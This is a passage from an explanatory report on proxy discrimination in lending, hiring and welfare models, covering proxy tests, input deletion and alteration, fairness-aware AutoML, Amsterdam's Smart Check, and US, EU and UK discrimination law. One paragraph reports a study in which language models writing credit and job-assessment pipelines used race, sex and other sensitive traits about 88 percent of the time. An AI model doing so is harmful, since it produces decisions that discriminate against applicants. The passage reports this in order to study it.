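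Sharma tried the test on the same census records that Weerts and colleagues used. It flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. It also flagged China, India and Vietnam as birthplaces that revealed whether someone was in the census category for Asian and Pacific Islander people. Mutual information had ranked being born in the United States above all three.

The result depends heavily on *B*, and the law does not set a value for it. In Californian data, Sharma found that at least 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with about 12 percent of people overall. The test flags education when *B* is 3, which puts the threshold at 0.28, but education passes easily when *B* is 10 and the threshold is 0.57. Sharma suggests using inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points.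 But if credit scores reveal too much about race, a reviewer who did this would approve other inputs that reveal just as much.

The test is also weak against complex proxies. The table shows the test's results, with *B* set to 10, for the examples from earlier sections, in which groups A and B are the same size. An input therefore passes unless at least 91 percent of the people in some region belong to one group.

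| Input | Most revealing value for group A | Share of those people in group A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 25 weak inputs | True | 60% | Passes |
| Postcode | Postcode 1 | 90% | Passes |
| Renting in the city | Yes | 90% | Passes |
| Number of the 25 inputs that are true | 16 or more | 97% | Flagged |

Each of the 25 inputs passes by a wide margin and would pass even with *B* at 3, which gives a threshold of 0.75. The test detects their combined effect only if a person or a program has already added them up and stored the total in its own column. Postcode, which preserved most of the old selectors' gap, also passes, but narrowly, and the test would flag it with *B* at 9.

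Sharma acknowledges that several inputs can each pass but together reveal the group, and relies on separate tests of a model's outcomes to deal with this. Using estimated race can also let a proxy pass. Suppose the estimates give true members of a group a 90 percent chance of belonging to it and everyone else a 10 percent chance. A region where 95 percent of people are members then appears to have 86 percent, and it passes. Sharma recommends lowering the threshold to compensate, which requires a sample of people whose race the lender knows.

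Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, which include a way to alter flagged inputs instead of deleting them. The experiments used only simulated and public data, so they don't show how many proxies the test would find in a lender's own records.

### Whether software can do the checking

Computers can check thousands of inputs as well as create them. If software took a hundredth of a second to test each of Rotterdam's 49,455 pairs of inputs, it would finish in just over eight minutes. The reporters used software to test all 315 inputs, and some lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues train thousands of versions of a model to find one that treats groups more equally.

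Software doesn't need to check the combinations one by one, either. Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the protected trait from all the inputs together. It should be the same kind of model as the one that makes the decisions, so that it can find the same kinds of patterns. This would expose the 25 weak inputs, because the second model would predict people's group correctly about 85 percent of the time. A reviewer would learn that the inputs contain a proxy, but could not trace it to one input or tell whether the decision model used the information.

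Checking more combinations also produces more false alarms. Dividing each of 315 inputs into ten regions and testing every region for five protected groups takes 15,750 tests. If each test had a 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless region, the software would raise nearly 800 false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce that number, but the software would also miss more real proxies, especially in small groups.

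Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, examined eight widely used AutoML tools, including DataRobot and H2O, from the point of view of someone in a personnel department. The tools did too little to help users find proxies or overlapping inputs, and mostly left users to notice bias for themselves.

Language models could do better, since they can use general knowledge about what a column means. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model examines a dataset, considers how its columns relate to past discrimination, and suggests which ones record sensitive traits. The user can correct these suggestions and choose a limit for the gap between groups, and the system then trains a model to keep the gap close to that limit. In tests on two public datasets with a limit of 5 percentage points, the gap in favourable predictions was between about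 4 and 6 points. This method needs data on group membership, but it can control the gap without finding the proxies behind it. Dai and colleagues did not measure how well the system could find proxies.

Language models may not check for the problem unless asked. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write programs that would train prediction models for tasks such as assessing credit and job performance. When the language models chose which columns to use, they included each sensitive trait, such as race or sex, about 88 percent of the time on average. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, could recognise useless columns, since it used only 11 percent of irrelevant details, such as a person's favourite colour, but 89 percent of the sensitive traits. When the language models wrote simple if-then rules instead, where using race is more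 obvious, they included sensitive traits about 59 percent of the time.

These traits had plain labels, so they should have been easier to spot than a hidden proxy. But Bui and colleagues studied what the models did when writing a program and didn't test whether they could find proxies when a reviewer asked. Most of the models were also older open ones, and newer models may do better at both tasks.

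### What would settle the question

Researchers could compare review methods by hiding known proxies in realistic data. They would start with copies of records that include people's actual race and sex. They would leave some copies unchanged and add to each of the others one revealing input, a pair of inputs that are revealing together, a revealing rare value, or 25 weakly revealing inputs. Experienced reviewers, people running statistical tests, and current language-model agents would each check the same copies without being told what had been added. The researchers would count the proxies each method found, its false alarms, and the hours of human work it needed.

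They would then repeat the trial with race replaced by estimates from names and addresses, which many lenders use. The drop in the number of proxies found would show how much reviewers lose by not knowing borrowers' actual race. A lender could run a similar comparison on its own model by asking a random sample of borrowers to state their race, though those who declined might differ from those who answered.

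## Whether removing or altering inputs reduces the harm

Deleting a proxy is the simplest response to finding one, but how much this helps depends on the inputs that remain. Suppose a model trained on the old selectors' decisions uses postcode and the 25 weak inputs from the earlier examples, all independent of one another within each group. Its scores retain about 22 points of the selectors' 30-point gap. Deleting postcode, by far the strongest proxy, lowers this to 15 points, and also deleting ten of the weak inputs lowers it to 12. To get below 5 points, reviewers would have to delete all but four of the 26 inputs.

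Those inputs had nothing to do with whether applicants were qualified, so removing them would not deprive the model of anything useful. But most real inputs carry some information about both the outcome and the group.

### Deleting inputs from a loan model

Gillis and Spiess tested the effect of removing inputs, using their simulated Boston borrowers. They trained a random forest on 2,000 borrowers, with about 50 variables for each, and used it to predict default for 2,000 others. When they left out race, the predicted risks of White, Black and Hispanic borrowers differed almost as much as when it was included. When they also left out the ten variables most correlated with race, the gaps narrowed but did not close.

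The first result follows largely from the simulation's design. By design, race had no effect on default beyond the borrowers' other traits, so a model that already had those traits gained little from race. The second result is more informative, because it shows that the remaining 40 or so variables could still separate the groups. But some of that separation reflects real differences in the simulated borrowers' risk, so a lender would not want to lose all of it.

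Deleting an input can also widen a gap. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives an artificial example with two yes/no inputs, where people whose two answers match nearly always have the favourable outcome. The table shows 100 people from each group.

| Answers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No to both | 60 | 5 |
| Yes to the first only | 25 | 20 |
| Yes to both | 15 | 75 |
| People with matching answers | 75 | 80 |

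A model with both inputs can identify the people whose answers don't match, so its average scores are close to the true rates of 75 and 80 percent. Without the first input, it cannot distinguish people who answered no to both from those who answered yes to the first only. Of these 110 people, 65 have the favourable outcome, so the model gives them all a score of 59 percent. Group A's average falls to 65 percent and group B's rises to 90 percent, widening the gap from 5 points to 25. Deleting the first input raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0 to 24.8 percent.

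Both inputs reveal group membership, so a reviewer would have had reason to delete either one. The reviewer could have discovered the problem only by retraining the model and measuring the gap again.

### Training with the trait and predicting without it

Deleting race or sex also lets other inputs absorb its effect. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 borrowers, and 80 people in group A but 20 in group B have a long credit history. Someone in group B with a short history has a 50 percent chance of repaying. A long history raises anyone's chance by 20 percentage points, and being in group A raises it by another 20, perhaps because of family wealth that the lender doesn't record.

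If the lender deletes the group column, its model gives people with long histories a score of 86 and people with short ones a score of 54. The difference is 32 points, although a long history is worth only 20. The other 12 points are there because a long history suggests that the borrower is in group A.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to remove those 12 points and keep the 20. The builder first trains the model with the group column included. In this example, training finds

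predicted chance = 50 + 20 × (long history) + 20 × (group A),

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The group column now accounts for the difference between groups, so the weight on credit history reflects only its effect within each group. When scoring applicants, the builder replaces each person's group with the average for everyone, which is 0.5 here:

score = 50 + 20 × (long history) + 20 × 0.5.

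Everyone with a long history scores 80 and everyone with a short one scores 60, whichever group they belong to.

| Inputs | Long history | Short history | Gap between groups' average scores | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and group | 90 in A, 70 in B | 70 in A, 50 in B | 32 | 0.178 |
| History only | 86 | 54 | 19 | 0.184 |
| History, with group set to its average | 80 | 60 | 12 | 0.188 |
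| Neither | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0.210 |

The method reduces accuracy somewhat, but much less than deleting credit history does. Pope and Sydnor illustrated it with data from a US system that predicts which unemployment claimants are likely to use up their benefits, so that states can offer them help finding work. They report that the method can eliminate proxy effects while preserving more accuracy than restricting the disputed inputs outright.

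Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on why the groups' outcomes differ. In this example, the scores predict that 76 percent of group A and 64 percent of group B will repay, when the true figures are 86 and 54. A lender would lose more money on group B than it expected. But if the difference came from prejudice in the records, the method would remove exactly the difference the builder wanted to remove. In the postcode example, it would give postcode no weight and score every qualified applicant 0.75. That would close the gap between the groups, whereas deleting only the group column left a gap of 19 points.

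The method leaves in place the 12-point gap that comes from group A's longer credit histories. Hellman would ask whether group B's histories are shorter because lenders discriminated against it in the past.

It also relies on having enough similar people in both groups. If almost nobody in group B had a long history, the model would learn the value of a long history almost entirely from group A and apply it to group B. A flexible model, such as a random forest, can make this worse, because it may learn a different pattern for each group and then predict poorly for combinations that are rare in the training data.

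Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) propose a newer method in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. They argue that an algorithm discriminates when, among people with the same true outcome, its inputs differ systematically between groups. For example, among defendants who would return to court if released, those from heavily policed areas may have more past arrests. The method measures such differences and removes them from the inputs.

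Arnold and colleagues applied a method of altering inputs to bail decisions in New York City. Courts there record whether defendants return only for those whom judges release, but cases reach judges almost at random, which helped the researchers estimate the missing outcomes. They found that the resulting algorithms eliminated discrimination, as they define it, and also predicted more accurately. Altering inputs therefore does not always reduce accuracy.

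### Automated searches that include fairness

Software that can build thousands of inputs to improve accuracy can also test how each set affects the gap between groups. Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan published an early system of this kind in 2021, in *Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness*. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, the software first combines the original columns in many ways, such as multiplying experience by education level or dividing age by gender. It then drops the sensitive columns and searches for a set of inputs that makes the model accurate and fair. The user helps choose the balance between the two.

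On three well-known datasets, the system was more accurate than other methods designed for fairness, and its results were similarly fair or fairer. But deleting the gender column doesn't remove gender from a column made by dividing age by gender. If the data code gender as 1 or 2 and nobody is over 80, any result above 40 must belong to someone coded 1. Any justification for using such an input has to rest on the model's measured results, because the list of inputs would misleadingly suggest that the model doesn't use gender.

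Later software considers fairness throughout the process of building a model. In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) compared two versions of a system that chooses which records and inputs to use, how to prepare them and which type of model to train. One version optimized only for predictive performance, while the other gave performance 80 percent of the weight and fairness 20 percent. Each search had a 30-minute limit, and the researchers collected 150 models from each version for each of three datasets.

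Fairness was measured as the difference between the highest and lowest group, with groups defined by combinations of traits, such as age, race and sex together. The table shows the averages without and with fairness in the search. A positive case is someone who has a high income, defaults on a credit card, or accepts a bank's offer.

| Data | Gap in positive predictions (points) | Gap in error rates (points) | Positive cases found |
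|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 45 → 43 | 99 → 97 | 64% → 61% |
| Credit-card default | 49 → 34 | 91 → 68 | 37% → 26% |
| Portuguese bank marketing | 41 → 29 | 73 → 63 | 48% → 39% |

Simões and Correia report that fairness improved by 14.5 percent on average, predictive performance fell by 9.4 percent, and the models used 35.7 percent less data. Averaging the nine fairness changes they list for the typical model gives a smaller improvement, about 10.5 percent. Their third measure, which compares how well a model ranks people in different groups, got worse on two of the datasets.

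The averages also combine very different results from different datasets. In the income data, including fairness changed little. In the credit-card data, the gaps shrank considerably, but the models then missed almost three-quarters of the people who defaulted. A search can always make groups look equal by selecting a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone. To discourage this, Simões and Correia made the share of positive cases a model finds part of their performance score.

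The gains did not depend on removing protected traits. The software could use them, and they remained common in the credit-card models. On average, the software cut the number of records by about 35 percent and the number of inputs by only about 15 percent. It also chose simple models, such as logistic regression, more often. The experiment therefore shows the effect of including fairness in the whole search, but not how much of that effect came from choosing different inputs.

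FairAgent, the system in which a language model suggests sensitive traits for the user to check, also controls the result directly. One of its training methods, adversarial debiasing, uses a second model trained to predict the sensitive trait from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. Dai and colleagues tested the system on the Adult income data and on predicting which of about 27,000 US law students would pass the bar exam. When the gap in favourable predictions was limited to about 5 points, accuracy on the income data was 82 to 84 percent, depending on the language model and training method, compared with about 76 percent for always predicting a low income.

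On the law school data, accuracy was about 90 percent in nine of the ten tests and 73 percent in the other. Dai and colleagues do not list the accuracy of a model without the limit, so it is unclear how much meeting the limit reduced accuracy.

### Changing an input's values

Sharma proposes altering a flagged proxy instead of deleting it. A lender might cap the recorded length of credit history, so that a very long history no longer reveals that an applicant is older but shorter ones still help to predict repayment. Sharma's method learns such changes automatically by training a second model to calculate a correction to the flagged value from each applicant's other inputs. Training penalises this model for large corrections and for any range of corrected values that still reveals group membership. The lender needs data on group membership to train this model but not to score applicants.

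In simulations with strong proxies that also predicted the outcome well, altering the input kept 68 to 90 percent of the accuracy the lender would have lost by deleting it, and all the proxies then passed Sharma's test. The improvement was smaller on real census data. A model that predicted whether Californians earned over $50,000 had an AUC of 0.896 with education and 0.887 without it. A light correction reduced the share of people recorded as "some other race" in the most revealing range of education from 29 to 24 percent and kept 89 percent of education's contribution to accuracy. A heavier correction reduced the share to 14 percent and kept 51 percent of that contribution.

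Adding random noise to education worked much worse, because enough noise to lower the share to 26 percent destroyed nearly all of education's contribution. Sharma's correction preserves more because it draws on the other inputs, but those inputs may together reveal group membership just as well as the original value did. In the simulations, Sharma deliberately included two inputs that each passed the test but together revealed the group. Sharma measured accuracy and how much the altered input revealed about group membership, but did not report whether the gap in the model's decisions narrowed.

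### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried both approaches on a model called Smart Check, which was meant to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025. The model had 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, their previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, while Rotterdam's model had 315. The city left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

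The city trained the model on the results of about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The inputs may have revealed nationality indirectly, and the earlier investigations may have treated the groups differently. The city then changed how much each person's record counted in training but kept the same inputs. On the existing data, this made the rates of wrongly flagged applications about equal for the two groups.

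In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city could not be confident that the model did not discriminate, and it ended the project that November.

The case is a reason for caution about relying on either a short, carefully chosen list of inputs or outcome tests. A gap that a builder closes on old records can reopen when different people apply. The pilot was also small, and only a fraction of 1,600 applicants would have been wrongly flagged in any one group, so chance could explain some of the reversal.

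### Choosing among equally accurate models

Different models often predict equally well but make mistakes about different people, so a developer may be able to narrow a gap between groups without reducing accuracy. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and a lender can approve either those with a steady job or those with a record of paying rent on time.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approved people who repay | B's approval rate ÷ A's |
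|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 60 | 30 | 81 of 90 | 0.50 |
| Rent paid on time | 48 | 42 | 81 of 90 | 0.88 |

A search based only on accuracy gives no basis for choosing between the two rules. Lenders call the second one a less discriminatory alternative. They look for such models by training many versions with different inputs and settings, then comparing their accuracy and the ratio in the last column. Automated feature engineering should make this search easier, because it produces many overlapping inputs that can replace one another with little effect on accuracy. Upturn (2023), a US advocacy group, asked the federal government for clear guidance on conducting these searches and on collecting or estimating the demographic data they require.

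The more versions of a model a lender tries, the more likely it is to pick one that looks fairer only by chance. Suppose it tests each version on 500 people from each of two groups and approves about half of them. The measured gap in approval rates will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. If the lender tested 1,000 versions with the same true gap, and the measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 10 points below the true one. Real versions make many of the same decisions, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the lender should still measure the chosen model's gap again on new applicants.

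Few alternatives match the original model exactly. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law review article, notes that the comparison is harder when two algorithms give similar but not identical results. If 79 of the people approved under the rent rule repaid, instead of 81, the lender would have to decide whether approving 12 more people from group B was worth two more defaults. Sharma reports the argument that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails to meet its business objective, and a small loss of accuracy might count as failing.

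Requiring alternative models to be equally accurate can also keep a faulty target in use. In the medical-cost example, the models that predicted illness identified more Black patients but were worse at finding the patients with the highest costs. A hospital that required alternatives to predict costs equally well would have rejected the illness models.

### Comparing input controls with outcome tests

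The evidence so far favours measuring outcomes, because a builder can't tell in advance whether deleting an input will narrow or widen a gap between groups. Gillis and Spiess conclude that anyone who cares about outcomes should move away from relying mainly on input restrictions. But researchers have mostly tested the methods separately, on different data and with different measures of fairness, so it isn't clear how much more a search based on outcomes can achieve.

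A lender that knows its applicants' race could compare these methods directly by training five models on the same records: one with every input, one without the flagged proxies, one with those proxies altered, one by Pope and Sydnor's method, and one by a search that limits the gap in approvals. Each model would approve the same number of new applicants. The lender would also approve a small random sample of the people the models rejected, to find out how many repay.

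The most useful results would be how many reliable borrowers each model approved in each group and how much it lost to defaults. The gap in approvals alone can mislead, because a lender can close it by rejecting more people from the favoured group. If deleting proxies got as many reliable borrowers in the disadvantaged group approved as the outcome-based search did, with the same default losses, input controls would be enough for that lender. Repeating the comparison a year later, with new applicants and no retraining, would show whether either result lasted longer than Amsterdam's correction did.

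## What discrimination law requires of model builders

Discrimination law has versions of both input controls and outcome tests. Disparate treatment law mostly concerns inputs, and forbids lenders from using a protected trait or deliberately using a proxy for it. Disparate impact law concerns the resulting decisions. Since April 2025, the US government has been trying to abolish disparate impact liability, while European law has kept it and added duties to look for bias in data.

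### The two tests on a lending model

*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes a hypothetical bank that predicts default from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint bank accounts they hold. Together, these two inputs explain all the variation in default risk. When a statistician adds marital status, a protected trait, both inputs lose all their predictive power because they worked only by revealing who was divorced. The bank's original model would still pass an input test unless a reviewer realised what a changed surname implied, or someone could prove that the bank had chosen that input to keep out divorced people.

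An outcome test starts from the bank's decisions. The US housing department, HUD, adopted a three-step version for housing in 2013 and now proposes to repeal it (HUD, 2026). The person suing must first show that a practice causes a disparity between groups. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest, such as limiting defaults. If the defendant succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying another practice that serves the same interest with less disparity.

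The lender in the earlier example who approved everyone with a steady job would lose at the third step. It approved group B at half the rate of group A, a ratio of 0.50. Federal employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and lenders often use that threshold. The lender could justify its rule by showing that its borrowers repaid their loans, but approving people who paid their rent on time worked equally well and had a ratio of 0.88. In the bank example, the alternative is military service, which predicts default just as well and is unrelated to marital status.

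### What each test misses

The 101 weak inputs from the earlier example would easily pass an input test, even though together they identify almost everyone's group. Each one looks harmless, and if software selected them, nobody intended to use them as a proxy.

An accurate model built on unjust records can pass the outcome test. If a lender approves only the borrowers from the earlier example who have long credit histories, it accepts 80 of 100 in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, a ratio of 0.25. But those borrowers are much more likely to repay than the ones it rejects, so the lender passes if no other available input predicts repayment as well. This is true even if group B's histories are short because earlier lenders turned its members away, since the test does not consider the cause of a disparity.

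When a model predicts a stand-in for the outcome of interest, the legal result depends on how the court defines the legitimate interest. The models trained to predict illness are not an equally good alternative to the medical-cost tool if a hospital's interest is predicting costs, but they are clearly better if its interest is finding the sickest patients.

### Federal law in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the change. An executive order can't repeal a statute or stop private lawsuits, so the order's effect depends on what each agency and court does next.

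The largest change for lenders came on 21 July 2026, when the CFPB's amendments to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, took effect. The amendments removed the "effects test" that had been in the regulation since 1977. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so on the agency's reading a bank would still break the law if it chose the surname input to avoid divorced people, but not if its software selected that input automatically.

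A federal court in Washington is considering whether the CFPB has read the Act correctly. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes both positions. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other statutes, and that the old test rested on legislative history. The plaintiffs reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, which they say covers effects as well as intentions. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the agency.

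Disparate impact claims have firmer support in housing law, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. In January 2026, HUD proposed a rule that would delete its three-step test for these claims and leave the subject to the courts. HUD objected that its existing rules presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups. The proposal was still not final in late April, when Lehman (2026) described it in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their practices whatever HUD does. The Act also covers home loans, so a person refused a mortgage can still bring a disparate impact claim under federal law, while a person refused a car loan faces a regulation that says no such claim exists.

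### State laws

Many states enforce their own discrimination laws. NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organisation, reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment. The Massachusetts attorney general had already reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student loan company, partly over a model that used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants.

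Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers both from using AI that has the effect of discriminating and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit comparing results by sex and race. The city sets no limit on the gap, so an employer can comply with the audit rule even if the audit shows a large one.

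### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched US case, Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that the screening tools in Workday's hiring software disadvantaged them because of race, sex, age or disability. Workday replies that its customers make the hiring decisions. Judge Rita Lin has let the applicants pursue the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, which could make a vendor directly liable for its model.

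In June 2026, Judge Lin also let a claim about proxies proceed. One applicant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argues that hiring tools can treat medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as signs of poor health. Lin has also ruled that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal early against the disparate impact claims under that law.

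Getting evidence has been harder. In May 2026 another judge decided that Workday did not have to hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand that data from them.

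On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the group, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not record it. Workday also says that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because people who got the job have little reason to join the suit, and employers with very different rejection rates could produce similar stories of rejection. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

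The dispute over evidence matters for the third step of the outcome test. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* argues that plaintiffs are the right people to search for less discriminatory alternatives, because a defendant has little incentive to search hard. That works only if plaintiffs have data to test, and Mobley and his fellow applicants have so far had trouble getting it.

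### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU equality law forbids indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone has complained. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also state what they assume the data measure, which should make it harder to overlook that a recorded outcome is only a stand-in for the one of interest.

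Under the same article, data should be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Those standards deal with gaps and mistakes better than with historical bias.

Article 10 also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In a case like Rotterdam's, a developer could use this exception to measure the gap between ethnic groups directly. Sex and age are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so developers don't need the exception to check for bias by those traits.

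Under the original Act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring, so developers need to check the current timetable.

Britain has no equivalent of Article 10, but under its Equality Act 2010, a practice that disadvantages a protected group must be a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Public bodies must also consider equality in their work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this second duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and nobody had to prove that it was. A British council using a fraud model therefore has a legal reason to look for proxies before anyone sues, whereas a private lender has no such general duty.

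### Quotas or neglect

Opponents of disparate impact liability fear that firms will protect themselves by equalizing their numbers across groups. In the credit-history example, a lender that approved 50 people from each group instead of everyone with a long history would reject 30 people in group A who each had a 90 percent chance of repaying and accept 30 in group B who each had a 50 percent chance. The number of loans would stay at 100, but expected defaults would rise from 14 to 26. The rejected people in group A could reasonably object that the lender had refused them because of their group.

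The U.S. Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision accepted disparate impact claims but warned that liability based on statistics alone could lead to quotas. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. A lender that sets separate cutoffs for different groups to avoid a disparate impact claim may therefore face a claim of intentional discrimination.

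The second and third steps are supposed to remove the need for quotas, because a lender should win if its model is justified and no comparable alternative exists. But they give less protection to a firm that cannot predict which alternatives a court will count as comparable, and would rather equalise approval rates across groups than pay for a trial.

Supporters of the liability answer that most proxies are accidental, so a law against intentional discrimination gives firms no reason to find them. It may even reward them for not looking, since a lender that finds a proxy and keeps it will find it harder to deny intent. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the new credit rule ends banks' legal obligation to test their algorithms for accidental bias. Two plaintiffs challenging the rule, BLDS and SolasAI, sell services that help lenders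 test for such bias, and they expect demand to fall. They have a financial interest in saying so, but they also know why their customers buy. Teams that do this testing are rare in industries outside lending, which also suggests that firms test less without a legal obligation.

Both fears could be justified, since some firms may adopt quotas while others stop testing. Neither side has good data on how often either has happened, and the change in US credit law is only a few months old.

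### Gillis's case against testing inputs

Talia Gillis, who ran the Boston mortgage simulation with Spiess, develops its legal consequences in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). She describes the fallacy as the belief that controlling a model's inputs controls discrimination. Because other inputs can act as proxies for race even when race is excluded, she thinks that even disparate treatment law, which has traditionally focused on inputs, needs evidence about outcomes.

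Gillis and Spiess propose that regulators test a lender's pricing rule before the lender uses it on customers. Regulators can do this because an algorithm, unlike a loan officer, always gives the same answer for the same application. A regulator would run every lender's rule on one set of test applicants. Suppose two lenders use an identical rule but attract different applicants, so that 85 percent of White and 80 percent of Black applicants satisfy it at the first lender, compared with 80 and 50 percent at the second. Judged on their own applicants, the lenders have gaps of 5 and 30 percentage points, but on the common set their gaps are the same. Gillis would also compare a new algorithm's gaps with those under the pricing method it replaces.

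A regulator using this test would still have to decide how large a gap is too large and which borrowers are similar enough to deserve the same price. The second decision brings back the argument about which inputs are legitimate. Averages can also hide unfairness to individuals. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not use the racial balance of its final promotions to defend a promotion exam that Black candidates failed more often.

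### Allowing only approved inputs

Prince and Schwarcz list both a ban on obvious proxies and traditional disparate impact liability among the ineffective solutions to proxy discrimination. Software can replace the banned proxies with others, as in their Huntington's example. Under disparate impact liability, showing that a proxy improves predictions helps a firm justify using it.

One of their proposals is to reverse the usual rule, so that firms may use only inputs the law has approved. US law already does this for individual health insurance, where premiums may vary only with age, location, tobacco use and family size. In lending, a regulator might approve income, debts and payment history. A lender could not then search through shopping records or social media, however well they predicted repayment, and a reviewer would have a short list of inputs to check.

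They also suggest requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected traits, to use only inputs with a plausible causal link to the outcome, and to use statistical methods such as Pope and Sydnor's. The causal requirement would exclude the surname input but might allow distance from work in a model that predicts who will quit.

An approved list of variables suits health insurance because the law deliberately makes healthy people share the costs of sick ones. Lending is not meant to share costs this way, and a list based on conventional credit files could exclude the people those files describe worst. Rent records might identify the reliable borrowers with incomplete files in the earlier example, but a lender could not use them until the regulator approved them.

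Gillis objects that approved inputs can still reveal race in combination. Automated feature engineering makes this problem worse. In the earlier example, a regulator could reasonably have approved both renting and living in a city as inputs, but multiplying them produced a strong proxy. The regulator would also have to approve the combinations, or else check the finished model's outcomes.
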